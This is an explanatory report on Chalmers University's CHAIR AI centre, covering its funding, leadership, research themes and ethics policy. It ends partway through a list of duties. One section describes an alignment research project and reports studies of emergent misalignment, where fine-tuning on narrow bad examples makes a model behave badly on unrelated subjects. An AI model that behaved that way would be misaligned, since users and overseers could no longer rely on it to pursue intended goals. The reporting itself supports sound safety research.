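# Chalmers AI Research Centre (CHAIR): funding, research, ethics work and ties to Olle Häggström

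## What CHAIR is, who pays for it and who runs it

The Chalmers AI Research Centre (CHAIR) is the artificial intelligence centre of Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. The university opened it in January 2019 with money from the Chalmers Foundation, which owns the university. CHAIR connects and supports researchers who hold posts in Chalmers' departments. It pays for research projects, seminars and workshops, and hosts a partnership with two companies and a hospital. According to Chalmers' *About CHAIR*, all research the centre supports has to fit at least one of three tracks: AI Foundations, AI for Science (AI as a tool for other research) and AI Applications.

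Researchers with an interest in AI join CHAIR, which is not a department, through a registration form and keep their existing jobs. Chalmers calls them "CHAIR Faculty". The members it lists come from computer science, electrical engineering and mathematics, but also from architecture, food science and marine technology. Ten come from outside the university: six from the Fraunhofer-Chalmers Centre, an institute for industrial mathematics, and four from Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg. Members share a meeting place in the physics building, which any of them can book.

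The research happens in Chalmers' departments. In one early project, *Software Engineering for AI/ML/DL*, the software engineer Jan Bosch and three colleagues worked with Malmö University, Saab, Volvo Cars and others. They planned to study, among other things, how to combine data from many copies of the same machine running in different surroundings. CHAIR paid for Chalmers' part from 2019 to 2022, but the researchers belonged to the Department of Computer Science and Engineering. The centre also gives smaller sums for shared activities. The *CHAIR Research Themes call for 2026*, for example, offered three grants of up to 500,000 SEK each. A paper or opinion on AI by a Chalmers professor is therefore not necessarily CHAIR's work, even if the professor is active in the centre.

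CHAIR, which focuses mainly on the university's own research, is also easy to confuse with Chalmers Next Labs, a research institute that the Chalmers group founded in 2023 as a limited company. According to Chalmers' *Major investment to broaden the reach of AI research in society*, Next Labs is hiring about ten senior researchers and engineers of its own to help companies and public authorities use AI.

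AI ethics mainly concerns the harms and fair use of present AI systems, including bias, privacy and accountability. AI safety aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and AI alignment is the part of it that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. These terms overlap and people use them differently, which matters at Chalmers. Olle Häggström, a Chalmers mathematician who writes on AI risk, uses "AI safety" mainly for existential risk. CHAIR's ethical policy, reproduced in Chalmers' *AI Ethics and societal impact*, lists "safety" as an ethical consideration alongside fairness, transparency, privacy and sustainability.

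### The founding and the 317 million SEK

The plan for CHAIR came out of the ICT Area of Advance, Chalmers' cross-department programme for information and communication technology. In June 2018, gdurisi, one of the planners, wrote in *A new Chalmers centre for artificial intelligence* that colleagues in the programme had been working on it for eight months, and that the Chalmers Foundation had decided that week to support the centre with 317 million SEK (about 31 million euros) over 2019–2028.

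The planners had three aims:

- to strengthen core AI research at Chalmers
- to start applied research in strategic areas such as autonomous driving and industrial automation
- to support education in AI

At a seminar that same week, they explained how CHAIR would relate to other Swedish initiatives, including the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a large national research programme, and a planned "AI arena & data factory" at a science park in Gothenburg. Part of the case for another centre was that researchers in different Chalmers departments did not talk to each other enough. gdurisi noted that a WASP call had led mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science to recruit doctoral students at the same time. This had got the professors talking, and joint courses were on the way. CHAIR was meant to encourage more such collaboration and to let Chalmers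 hire more AI faculty.

The aims later changed slightly. *Professor of AI/Machine learning and Scientific Leader of CHAIR Centre*, a Chalmers job advertisement that was online in May 2024, combines the two research aims into one and makes coordinating AI work across the university a separate goal. It also lists AI ethics, which the 2018 list left out, as a "complementary" activity across all the goals, together with gender balance and innovation.

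CHAIR formally started in January 2019. Its public kick-off was on 4 March, according to the Fraunhofer-Chalmers Centre, which described itself as an integral part of CHAIR. AI Sweden's *Initiative seminar advancing AI Chalmers AI Research Center* announced the kick-off as the opening of a two-day seminar at the Lindholmen conference centre, with keynotes, panel discussions and an exhibition.

The figure of 317 million SEK rests only on gdurisi's post, written within days of the decision by someone who had worked on the plan. The post is good evidence of the pledge, but not of what CHAIR later received or spent. Chalmers names CHAIR and Genie, a gender-equality programme, as the Foundation's two investments in the university, but gives a sum only for Genie, 300 million SEK over ten years. If the CHAIR figure is right, the two grants are about the same size. Spread evenly over ten years, 317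 million SEK is a little under 32 million a year. It is also about a fifth of the 1,580 million SEK that the Foundation received at its formation, when Sweden wound up its employee funds (public funds that had bought shares in companies on behalf of wage earners). Inflation since then makes the real share smaller.

The founders expected industry to invest too, and gdurisi wrote that this might double the total budget, which would mean some 630 million SEK over the decade. It is not clear whether industry invested anywhere near enough to do so. Chalmers now says that the Foundation, the university and industry partners co-finance CHAIR, but gives no amounts. The national AI organisation AI Sweden called CHAIR "one of the largest self-financed AI research initiatives" in *Daniel Gillblad will help bridge the gap between AI application and research* (2021). That fits a centre funded mostly with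 Chalmers money at the time, but AI Sweden gave no figures either.

A search in December 2026 found no annual report, evaluation or post-2028 plan for CHAIR. Chalmers' regular reporting is at a higher level than individual centres. According to its *Consolidated reporting*, the university each year produces an annual review for the state, a sustainability report and two annual reports, one for the university company and one for the Foundation. If anyone has published CHAIR's accounts, they are most likely in the Foundation's annual reports.

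The ten-year pledge runs out in two years. The Foundation funds strategic projects like CHAIR from the return on its capital and chooses the areas itself, so a second decade would presumably require a new decision. Its largest recent commitment is to a different programme, which Chalmers calls internal basic funding. From 2025 the Foundation is putting in 100 million SEK a year, which gives about twenty researchers at a time 5 million SEK each per year for five years, to spend on research of their own choosing. The goal is to continue for ten years and to raise the sum to 200–250 million SEK a year after an evaluation at the halfway point. That is at least three times CHAIR's yearly average. The programme shows that the Foundation has moved towards backing individual researchers across all subjects. Chalmers announced it without mentioning CHAIR, but this is weak evidence about the centre's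 prospects, since AI researchers can presumably receive the money too.

### Who decides what

The Foundation's board is the highest decision-making body of the Chalmers group. Chalmers tekniska högskola AB, the company that runs the university, is below the board and teaches and does research under agreements with the Swedish state. The university's ICT Area of Advance hosts CHAIR.

CHAIR has its own steering group, which approved the centre's ethical policy on 9 May 2019, four months after the centre started. An ethics committee under Häggström had drafted the policy. A management group runs the centre day to day. Chalmers' *Contact CHAIR*, in a version from 12 November 2026, lists five people: two researchers, an administrative coordinator, a financial officer and a communications officer. The researchers are Fredrik Johansson, the director, and Karl de Fine Licht, the co-director for the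 ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. The staff is small for a centre that serves a whole university, but other people supervise most of the work that CHAIR pays for.

The CHAIR Consortium joins Chalmers with the telecommunications equipment maker Ericsson, the truck and bus maker Volvo Group, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. Chalmers' *CHAIR Core partners* lists the consortium's areas of interest as transport, life science and health, engineering, automation and the internet of things (networks of connected devices), and smart networks. The partners also want to build knowledge of the foundations of AI where these areas need it. They run joint research projects, hold seminars and workshops, receive guest researchers and prepare applications for outside funding.

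A Core Partners Board, on which every core partner has a representative, governs the consortium. The board proposes and plans the consortium's activities and decides on joint research projects. This remit doesn't give the companies a vote on the rest of CHAIR, such as the research themes or the ethical policy. But by helping to choose joint projects, the companies influence which problems some Chalmers researchers work on. All five areas of interest are practical and close to the partners' own businesses.

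The May 2024 advertisement, however, described the consortium as still under development and mentioned an Industrial Advisory Board, which the centre's new Scientific Leader was to lead. It is unclear how the advisory board relates to the Core Partners Board, or whether it still meets.

### Directors and scientific leaders

Ivica Crnkovic, a professor of software engineering who had earlier worked at the engineering company ABB, led CHAIR in its first year. His biography in *Keynote speakers*, the programme of the computing conference ICSOC 2019, lists him as director of both CHAIR and its host, the ICT Area of Advance. He was very probably CHAIR's first director, although the biography does not use the word "first". He was also one of the four Chalmers participants in the software engineering project that CHAIR began to fund in 2019. Such overlap is hard to avoid at a centre that draws its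 leaders from the university's active researchers.

Daniel Gillblad took over on 1 October 2021, two days after AI Sweden announced the appointment. Gillblad, who has a doctorate in computer science and works on machine learning and large-scale data mining, remained co-director of AI Sweden, which works to speed up the use of AI in Swedish companies and public bodies. He held both jobs deliberately, because CHAIR's closest partners were also partners of AI Sweden and he wanted to connect the Swedish AI world more closely. *Daniel Gillblad*, a speaker profile from the conference organiser DLD, still lists him in both roles and on a panel at a 2023 summit. No announcement of his departure from CHAIR turned up. By the summer of 2026 AI Sweden listed him as its Scientific Advisor, and CHAIR's management team that November did not include him.

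Meanwhile Chalmers had looked for a scientific head. The advertisement of May 2024 offered a permanent full professorship in computer science to someone who would also become Scientific Leader of CHAIR, with a mandate to shape the centre "for the coming decade". The Scientific Leader would write the research agenda, follow up projects, develop the calls for new ones and sit in the management group. Chalmers proposed to divide the professor's time as follows, and left room to discuss it later:

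| Share of time | Work |
|---|---|
| 25% | Scientific Leader of CHAIR |
| 50% | researcher or research leader in CHAIR's AI projects |
| 25% | departmental duties, including teaching |

In a 40-hour week, that leaves ten hours for steering the centre. Most of the job was research with CHAIR's support, which again fits a centre that works through the departments' people. Nobody on the 2026 management team has the title of Scientific Leader, so either Chalmers did not fill the post in that form or the holder has left it.

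Chalmers did announce a part-time Scientific Advisor, Alexandre Proutiere, a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm with a doctorate in applied mathematics from the École Polytechnique in Paris. The announcement is undated, but it describes the Swedish AI Commission's *Roadmap for Sweden* as recent and mentions that year's Almedalen Week, a political festival held every summer, which suggests mid-2025. Proutiere named three possible tasks: refining the research agenda, partly through strategic recruitment; strengthening ties with industry and public organisations; and finding ways for researchers and courses to keep up with a fast-moving field. The first two are close to what the advertisement had asked of a Scientific Leader, but Proutiere kept the KTH professorship and, as an advisor, may not have the powers the advertisement described.

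Fredrik Johansson was CHAIR's deputy director when he welcomed Proutiere, and had become its director by 12 November 2026, roughly sixteen months later. He is an associate professor who joined Chalmers in 2019 after a postdoctoral position at MIT. He leads the Healthy AI Lab, which develops machine learning methods that help doctors choose treatments. According to WASP's *Building Healthy AI* (December 2025), much of this work is theoretical and concerns how to estimate the effect of a treatment from messy or incomplete data, learn from small samples, and make models that clinicians can interpret. These questions bear on whether a system is reliable enough to use on patients and are not closely related to existential risk.

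### The Swedish ELLIS unit

Proutiere is also the nearest thing to a link between CHAIR and the new Swedish unit of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. ELLIS is a network of research sites with a particular strength in machine learning. ELLIS's *Unit Sweden* gives 1 April 2026 as the unit's date of establishment. ELLIS announced it in May together with six other units, and it was officially inaugurated in October. KTH coordinates the unit, and its other initial core members are Chalmers, Linköping University and Uppsala University, according to WASP's *ELLIS adds seven new units one of them in Sweden* (2026).

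Chalmers thus takes part as a university, and neither ELLIS nor WASP mentions CHAIR when describing the unit. The unit's three research themes (foundations of AI, AI for scientific discovery, AI for engineering and society) look much like CHAIR's three tracks, but this is a common way to divide the field and doesn't indicate a formal tie. Proutiere and the roboticist Danica Kragic lead the unit. ELLIS's *Sweden gains a new AI unit in leading European network* presents him as a KTH professor and doesn't mention his post at Chalmers. Members of the CHAIR Faculty may well join the unit's work, but the public record shows no role for the centre itself.

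## How CHAIR supports research, and where safety research sits

CHAIR has three broad, permanent research tracks: AI Foundations, AI for Science and AI Applications. None is specifically for safety research, so safety researchers who want the centre's support have to fit their work into one of them. The most natural fit is AI Foundations, which covers AI methods and the theory behind them. Chalmers also adds temporary research themes to concentrate effort, each within one of the tracks. Researchers propose and run these themes.

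### From call to workshop

The 2026 call for themes closed on 28 February and covered the year from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027. Doctoral students and postdocs could help organise a theme but not lead it. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg, which shares some departments with Chalmers, could take part if they already worked with Chalmers colleagues. At least one main organiser had to hold a post at Chalmers or in a shared department. Chalmers advised applicants to make their themes slightly broader than most workshops at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, but much narrower than NeurIPS itself.

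CHAIR's Scientific Committee was to judge the proposals on three criteria:

- the quality of the planned activities, including their feasibility, their value for money and how well they would spread knowledge and build a community
- the strength of the organisers' research, their networks and their experience of hosting events
- interest in the theme at Chalmers and elsewhere

These criteria favour a good programme of events over a good research plan. None of them concerns safety or ethics, though the centre has a separate ethical policy.

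Organisers may spend their grant of up to 500,000 SEK on activities such as seminars, workshops, doctoral courses, summer schools and meetings with industry. They may not spend it on their own salaries, their ordinary conference travel, or hardware and materials. CHAIR also lends them its administrative, communications and financial staff, puts them in touch with companies and public bodies, and provides rooms for small events.

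Together the three grants come to at most 1.5 million SEK, or about 4.7% of the Chalmers Foundation grant's yearly average of 31.7 million. That average is only a rough guide to CHAIR's budget for the year, because the Foundation may have spread its money unevenly and the university and industry partners also contribute. The themes are CHAIR's most visible activity, but they clearly cost little. Most of the money presumably goes to other things, such as research projects and staff.

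No announcement of the three winners was found. Chalmers' *CHAIR research* listed four current themes in October 2026, one more than the number of grants in the call. Two of them, Mathematical Foundations of AI and Cognition, Reasoning and AI in Collaboration, were not on the list in 2024, so they are the most likely winners. The third grant may have gone to one of the two older themes, with the other funded from a different source.

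Mathematical Foundations of AI is a good example of what a theme does. Its organisers argue that engineers build AI without basic principles, adding pieces as problems come up, and that this could cause harm in the long run. According to Chalmers' *Mathematical Foundations of AI*, they want to know "when and why modern models misbehave". To find out, they hold regular seminars and community retreats, and they held an international workshop in June 2026.

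The workshop's programme, *Mathematical Foundations of AI*, lists fifteen talks over three days. They covered transformers (the architecture behind large language models), diffusion models (which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step) and associative memories (networks that recall a whole pattern from part of it). None of the titles refers to alignment or safety. The theme's description gives misbehaving models as a reason for the research, but the workshop covered basic science.

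### The themes since 2023

The organisers of four themes presented their work in September 2023 (Chalmers, *CHAIR faculty meeting*). In August 2024 Chalmers added a fifth theme and extended the other four for another year, so all five ran into 2025 (Chalmers, *Large language models in new AI research theme*).

| Theme | September 2023 | August 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Scientific Data Analysis | yes | yes | yes |
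| Structured Learning | yes | yes | yes |
| Interpretable AI | yes | yes | no |
| AI and Robotics for Health and Rehabilitation | yes | yes | no |
| Large Language Models for Mathematics and Programming | no | yes | widened into Cognition, Reasoning and AI in Collaboration |
| Mathematical Foundations of AI | no | no | yes |

Judging by its name, the health and rehabilitation theme was the most applied. The AI for Scientific Data Analysis theme, led by Giovanni Volpe of the University of Gothenburg, is for physicists, chemists, biologists and astronomers who could use machine learning but find it hard to get started. According to Chalmers' *AI for Scientific Data Analysis*, the theme brings them together with colleagues who already use the methods, for example to track particles, and offers conference scholarships to early-stage researchers and fellowships for inviting collaborators.

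The leaders of the language-model theme, Moa Johansson and Johan Wästlund, wanted to pair models such as ChatGPT with proof assistants, programs that check each step of a proof by fixed logical rules. The models can suggest an unexpected step in a proof, but they also make things up (Chalmers, 2024). The widened theme also draws on cognitive science for new designs. It has since organised a meeting for European researchers in the field, which Chalmers advertised as an *AI for Maths networking workshop*. The theme's stated purpose was better tools for mathematicians and programmers, though proof checking is also useful for safety because it lets people rely on a result without trusting the system that produced it.

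Interpretable AI and Structured Learning come closer to safety.

### Interpretable AI

The Interpretable AI theme was about models whose decision process a person can follow and, if necessary, correct. Many AI systems are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but not how the system got from one to the other. A clerk at a bank that uses a large neural network to assess loan applications might see only that an application was refused. If the bank instead scores applications by adding points for income and subtracting points for debts, the clerk can see which item led to the refusal and may notice that the debt figure is wrong.

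The explanations are mostly for people who use a system or work next to it. Chalmers' *Interpretable AI* lists healthcare, personal finance and traffic as areas where they matter most, and mentions projects on conversational AI, forestry management and route planning for multiple vehicles. The outputs it names are ten events in 2023 and 2024. At one, in June 2024, Sonia Chernova of the Georgia Institute of Technology talked about explanations for end-users such as doctors and drivers (*Toward Concept-Based Explanations for Intelligent Systems*). In January 2024, Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University spoke about models that are interpretable by design (*Learning interpretable-by-design AI models within latent deep foundation feature spaces*). Four of the ten events were about robots, and where "safety" appears in their titles, it seems to mean preventing robots from injuring people beside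 them.

AI safety researchers also want to know why a model does what it does, but they often need more than the reasons for one decision, which are enough for a doctor checking a recommendation. They may want to find out whether a network has learned a goal that its developers never intended. Such a goal could stay hidden through thousands of sensible decisions. Transparent models avoid this problem but do little to solve it for the most capable language models, because developers don't build those models that way.

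### Structured Learning

Researchers in the Structured Learning theme use what they already know about their data to make models "safer, more trustworthy and generalize better", according to Chalmers' *AI Structured Learning 2026 Workshop*. One kind of structure is symmetry, which means that some properties stay the same or change predictably when the data is rotated or rescaled.

Suppose a network has to predict the energy of a two-atom molecule from the positions of its atoms. If one atom is at (0, 0) and the other at (1, 0), a quarter turn moves the second atom to (0, 1). The energy stays the same, but the network's input changes, so its prediction may change too. The usual remedy is to add training examples, but covering a full turn in ten-degree steps takes 36 copies of each molecule, and many more in three dimensions. If the network instead receives only the distance between the atoms,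 which is 1 in both positions, whatever it learns from one orientation automatically holds for all the others.

A network is invariant if rotating its input doesn't change its output, so f(Rx) = f(x), where R is the rotation, x the input and f the network. Some outputs should rotate with the input, as the forces on a molecule's atoms do, and these need an equivariant network, for which f(Rx) = R f(x). *Geometry and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, a Chalmers thesis, develops the theory of equivariant networks and studies how much they reduce the training data needed. The reduction depends on choosing the right symmetry. For example, a network given only the distances between atoms can't distinguish a molecule from its mirror image, although some drugs act differently from their mirror images.

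Building in symmetries of this kind is probably particularly valuable when a model has to generalise beyond its sample, as Soledad Villar of Johns Hopkins University argued at a Chalmers-hosted seminar in May 2023. Villar meant the symmetries that come from a researcher's own choices, such as which way the axes point. Two of the theme's organisers, Simon Olsson and Rocío Mercado, run that seminar series, but it predates the theme, so it doesn't count among the theme's results.

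The theme's clearest output is a yearly workshop. It began with an afternoon meeting on 5 May 2023, which Chalmers announced as a *Kickoff*. The *AI Structured Learning 2024 Workshop* had places for 100 people, and the fourth workshop, in 2026, filled up. Topics in 2026 included uncertainty quantification, which estimates how reliable a model's predictions are, and inverse problems, which involve inferring causes from measurements. The ideas have also spread to the Mathematical Foundations theme. At that theme's June workshop, *Geometric Deep Learning* (Persson, 2026) moved from symmetry in physics to symmetry in neural networks and then to weather prediction.

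So "safer" in this theme mainly means making fewer bad predictions on data unlike the training data. This matters in drug design and medical imaging, two of the uses Chalmers gives. This kind of safety has much less to do with whether a language model does what its users intend.

### The alignment project

One project at Chalmers, "Theoretical Model Organisms of Misalignment", deals directly with alignment. It is a collaboration between Stefano Sarao Mannelli, an assistant professor at the university with a doctorate in theoretical physics, and Andrew Saxe, a professor at University College London (UCL). Sarao Mannelli worked under Saxe for almost four years before moving to Gothenburg in September 2024.

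The money comes from OpenAI, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, awarded it through the Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI launched in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants. The fund had £27 million in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

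Sarao Mannelli (2026), in a CV from June, lists the grant as £969,811.36, close to the fund's ceiling of £1 million and about twice its average grant. At roughly 12 SEK to the pound, it is also more than twenty times the largest grant a CHAIR theme could get in 2026, though it is unclear whether the sum also covers the London half of the project. A second grant from the fund looks unlikely for now. AISI had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

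The researchers' main idea is that alignment is path-dependent, meaning that whether a model turns out well depends on the data, the architecture, the algorithm and how they interact throughout training. Chalmers' *Postdocs in Theoretical Foundations of AI Safety* (2026), the job advertisement for the project, contrasts this with treating alignment as a "static property". The researchers aim to replace trial and error with quantitative laws that predict when and why harmful capabilities appear.

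In biology, a "model organism" is a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study because it is simple and breeds fast. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post from Anthropic, applied the term to deliberate laboratory demonstrations of the kinds of failure that might pose existential threats. Hardly any strong evidence about such failures existed at the time, and the demonstrations were meant to supply it. Sarao Mannelli and Saxe want theoretical model organisms, in the form of mathematical models simple enough to analyse exactly. Sarao Mannelli has long worked this way, reducing a learning problem to a small solvable model that still shows the behaviour in question.

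A textbook example, not a result of the project, shows how the path can matter even in a tiny model. Let a network multiply its input x by a number a and then by a number b, so that its output is abx. Train it until ab = 1. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this. If training proceeds by very small steps that each reduce the squared error (gradient descent), the quantity a² − b² stays constant throughout, so the starting point determines the final pair:

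| | Start | End | a² + b² at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced network | a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | a = 1, b = 1 | 2 |
| Lopsided network | a = 1.94, b = 0 | a ≈ 2, b ≈ 0.5 | about 4.25 |

The two networks now give the same answer to every input, so testing their answers cannot tell them apart. If someone trains both further towards a new target, the product ab initially changes at a rate proportional to a² + b², so the lopsided network loses its old behaviour about twice as fast. This difference would matter if the old behaviour were a safety measure.

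Researchers call larger versions of this model deep linear networks. Applicants to the Chalmers post had an advantage if they had worked with these networks or with teacher–student models, in which one network learns from the answers of another whose rule the researcher knows exactly. The main uncertainty in the project is whether laws from such models hold for large language models. The new postdocs are supposed to test the laws by experiment, and advisers from Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind/Mila are supposed to keep the work relevant to frontier systems.

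The Gothenburg post covers fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), inductive bias (a network's built-in preference for some solutions over others) and ways to prevent misalignment. *Research Fellow* (I-Chun, 2026), a notice for the London post, emphasises how a network's depth affects what it learns. It lists three applications: removing knowledge from a model, the effectiveness of safety fine-tuning, and emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow area, such as risky financial advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

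Other researchers' experiments on emergent misalignment give mixed support to the idea of path-dependence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models. The models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared different learning schedules for the same fine-tuning and found no meaningful difference between them. In most cases, misalignment rose as the model fitted the bad examples more closely.

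The two results are compatible. How far training has gone seems to matter a lot, while the route to a given point mattered little in that set-up. The project's idea is more interesting if the route matters too, as it did in the toy network, but the evidence here is so far against that. However, those schedules varied only the fine-tuning, so differences in a model's earlier training could still have an effect.

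No 2026 paper from the project was found, which is unsurprising because Chalmers was still taking applications for the post in March. Sarao Mannelli's CV shows one use of the grant, a study of how machine learning systems come to treat some groups of people worse than others. Under the field's definitions, that study is as much AI ethics as AI safety. Chenxiao Ma, a doctoral student in the group, spoke at the June workshop about the related problem of how data imbalances affect how diffusion models learn.

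### Links between the project and CHAIR

Chalmers did not mention CHAIR in the job advertisement. The post is in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering and has outside funding, so CHAIR does not run the project and, as far as is publicly known, does not fund it.

However, Sarao Mannelli, who leads Chalmers' alignment project, also leads CHAIR's Mathematical Foundations of AI theme, according to the CV, and helped to organise the 2026 Structured Learning workshop. Chalmers lists Flavio Nicoletti, a postdoc in Sarao Mannelli's group, as the contact for the June workshop. The theme and the project both use statistical physics and deal with why models misbehave. CHAIR therefore gives Sarao Mannelli money and an audience for research close to the alignment project. The connection is real but modest, and it runs through one small group.

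AI risk also had a small place at the centre's own conference, Chalmers AI Days, on 29 and 30 October 2026. The keynotes were about optical computing, AI hardware that uses light, medical triage and inventing problems worth solving. According to the Chalmers programme, a 45-minute panel on the first afternoon discussed the AI risks that had been in the news. The panel's speakers were Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins and Chalmers, and Julie Josse, who works on machine learning for medicine at the French institute Inria. Sarao Mannelli was not on the programme.

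## What the ethics policy requires and who applies it

CHAIR's ethical policy, which Chalmers still publishes on the centre's website, dates from 9 May 2019 and is about 400 words long. It applies to all the centre's research projects and other activities, including those with outside partners. Part of it covers how researchers propose projects and who is responsible for them. The rest sets out principles for deciding which AI systems researchers should build.

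### Proposals and responsibility

Researchers have to consider ethics from the start of a project, while they are still planning it and applying for money, because changes are easier then. For example, a group that wants to train a model on patient records can still decide to collect fewer details about each patient, but this is much harder once the model is finished. The policy therefore commits CHAIR to instructing applicants, in every call for project proposals, to address ethical considerations explicitly.

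Project managers and participants bear full responsibility for the ethics of their project. CHAIR's leadership must encourage informed discussion of ethical issues and support only projects that adequately address them. CHAIR can enforce the policy only by withholding money or other help. The policy provides no way to stop a project halfway or to check for problems that appear later, and a group that CHAIR turns down can look for money elsewhere.

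Some funders require more than CHAIR does. Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026) sets out the procedure for Eurostars, a European funding programme for innovative small companies and their partners. Applicants assess the ethics of their own project, and independent experts then review every application that reaches the evaluation panel. The experts can set requirements for the project, and the process continues throughout the project. CHAIR's policy requires neither independent reviewers nor later checks, which seems reasonable for a series of seminars but less so for a project that builds a system for hospitals.

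### Weighing harm against benefit

The policy's overarching principle is that nobody should build or disseminate an AI system unless its benefits clearly outweigh its risk of causing harm. The word "clearly" puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build or disseminate the system. If harm and benefit look about equal, or if nobody can tell which is larger, they should not go ahead. Strictly applied, the rule also excludes some systems that would do slightly more good than harm.

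The principle covers building and dissemination, but not study. It therefore doesn't apply to a theorem about how neural networks learn or to a workshop on such theorems, though the rest of the policy does.

In many cases, researchers have to consider how a system affects third parties and the environment, as well as its developers, owners and users. For example, a route planner might save a haulage company time by sending its trucks past a school. The company, its drivers and its customers would all gain, so an assessment limited to them would miss the main problem, which is the effect on the school.

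Commercial, military or other considerations may never override the principle. Commercial and military research can still go ahead if the benefits are clearly larger. How strict the clause is depends on what counts as a benefit, which the policy leaves open apart from some examples. If profits or a stronger national defence count, commercial and military considerations are already part of the weighing and don't have to override it. If they don't count, a project with mainly military benefits could hardly ever pass. The policy's examples of good consequences include equity, accessibility for disabled people, humanitarian action and environmental protection. These favour the stricter reading, but other benefits may also count.

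The policy also does not treat an action as acceptable just because it is legal. This mattered more in 2019 than it does now, because the European Union did not adopt its AI Act until 2024, but law still tends to lag behind the technology.

Finally, researchers have to consider indirect and longer-term consequences. The policy gives two examples: a system might contribute to an AI arms race, or become part of a larger system that can "spiral out of control". The second is a typical concern of AI safety and the closest the policy comes to existential risk, a term it does not use. It may have been included because Häggström, who chaired the ethics committee, was disappointed with how the EU's new guidelines treated long-term risks. A month before CHAIR approved the policy, Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agreed with the philosopher Thomas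 Metzinger, a member of the group that wrote the guidelines, who complained that the final version had lost its real substance on the subject. Häggström did not mention CHAIR's policy in that post, so this explanation is a guess.

### An invented proposal

A hypothetical example shows how much the policy decides. Suppose a Chalmers group and a company ask CHAIR to support software that lets a swarm of cheap drones fly without a pilot to search a forest for a missing person. They plan to publish the code and expect it to save five lives a year for ten years, but an armed group could adapt it to hunt people.

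The applicants would have to discuss this danger in the proposal and could not dismiss it on the grounds that publishing the code is legal or that the company needs the product. They would have to consider the people an armed group might attack, and probably also the privacy of hikers the drones film, even though neither group will own or operate a drone. They would also have to ask whether the code might encourage rival armies to build their own swarms.

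The hard part is the weighing itself. Suppose everyone agrees that an armed group with the software would kill 1,000 people, but three reviewers disagree about how likely this is:

| Chance of misuse | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Should the group build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 50 | yes |
| 4% | 40 | 50 | depends on what "clearly" means |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | no |

All three reviewers would be following the policy, because it gives no method for estimating the chance of misuse and no threshold for how much larger the benefits must be. It also doesn't require reviewers to multiply the chance of misuse by the number of deaths it could cause, so a reviewer who gives extra weight to the worst case could reject the project at a 1% chance of misuse.

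Another reviewer might argue that armies will develop such software anyway, so the project adds almost nothing to the harm. The policy leaves open whether this argument counts. The argument is dangerous because if every research group accepts it, together they help produce the arms race that the policy requires them to consider.

The applicants could also change their plan and give the code only to rescue services. That would lower the chance of misuse and might change the decision from no to yes. A short policy like this one probably helps most by prompting such changes, which researchers can make without agreeing on any numbers.

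Weighing is even harder for systems that could spiral out of control. A one-in-ten-million chance of a billion deaths also comes to 100 expected deaths, but nobody can confidently estimate such a small chance for a single project. The policy requires researchers to think about such outcomes but gives them almost no help in reaching a conclusion.

Ruling out certain uses altogether would avoid some of this weighing, but CHAIR's policy names no domain as off-limits for AI decision making. The ethics committee later took up the idea at a public half-day meeting. AI Sweden's *Workshop on Ethics, AI, Technology and Society* lists, among the questions for discussion, whether some domains should be entirely off-limits.

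### Whether the calls mention ethics

The promise about calls is the easiest part of the policy to check, and the 2026 call for research themes seems at first to break it. The call's published text, including its criteria, does not mention ethics. Although the promise refers to "projects", it probably covers themes too, because Chalmers calls the winning themes "funded projects".

However, applicants also had to fill in a template, a separate Word file with "2025" in its title, and it is unclear whether it includes questions about ethics. If it does, CHAIR kept its promise, though the published criteria did not tell the Scientific Committee to use the answers. Ethics could also come up in the detailed project plan that winners submit within the first month, but the policy requires attention to ethics at the proposal stage, before CHAIR chooses the winners. Some other instructions are not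 public either, since Chalmers keeps the details of how to apply for initiative funding on its intranet.

The smaller grants within a theme are simpler to apply for. Chalmers' *Grants within AI for Scientific Data Analysis* lists what researchers must email to request funding for a conference trip or a visit from a collaborator. The list includes a brief motivation and a budget, but nothing on ethics. This hardly matters for a conference trip, which most people would not call a project.

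Research projects are a more serious test, because they can produce systems that people use. Eighteen months after CHAIR adopted the policy, Durisi (2020), in *Annual reporting workshop of Chalmers AI research centre*, counted more than 40 presentations of projects that the centre had at least partly funded. Durisi's reflections on the day cover recruitment, gender balance and the scattered state of AI research at Chalmers, but not ethics. This is weak evidence that ethics played no part, because a short blog post can easily leave things out. It is also unclear what the calls for those projects required of applicants.

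The policy also covers the joint projects that the Core Partners Board chooses, but Chalmers describes the board's work without mentioning an ethics check. The rule against putting commercial considerations first probably matters most for these projects, since companies sit on the board.

### From a committee to a co-director

The ethics committee was new when it drafted the policy. Häggström wrote on 4 April 2019 that he had recently become its chair. According to AI Sweden, the committee also ran public seminars to encourage "informed discussion" of ethical issues. The policy contains the same phrase. There is no public sign that the committee vetted individual projects.

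CHAIR's co-director, Karl de Fine Licht, is now responsible for ethics. The date of the change is not public. The committee's last known activity is a half-day meeting, which WASP's *Two upcoming events by CHAIR* (2021) dates to 13 October 2021. De Fine Licht was in the management team by November 2026, so CHAIR probably made the change in those five years. No announcement of the committee's closure has surfaced, but Chalmers now mentions it only as the body that prepared the policy.

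Chalmers gives the co-director five duties:

- organising seminars and conferences
- helping researchers to address ethical principles, and taking part in research on the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI
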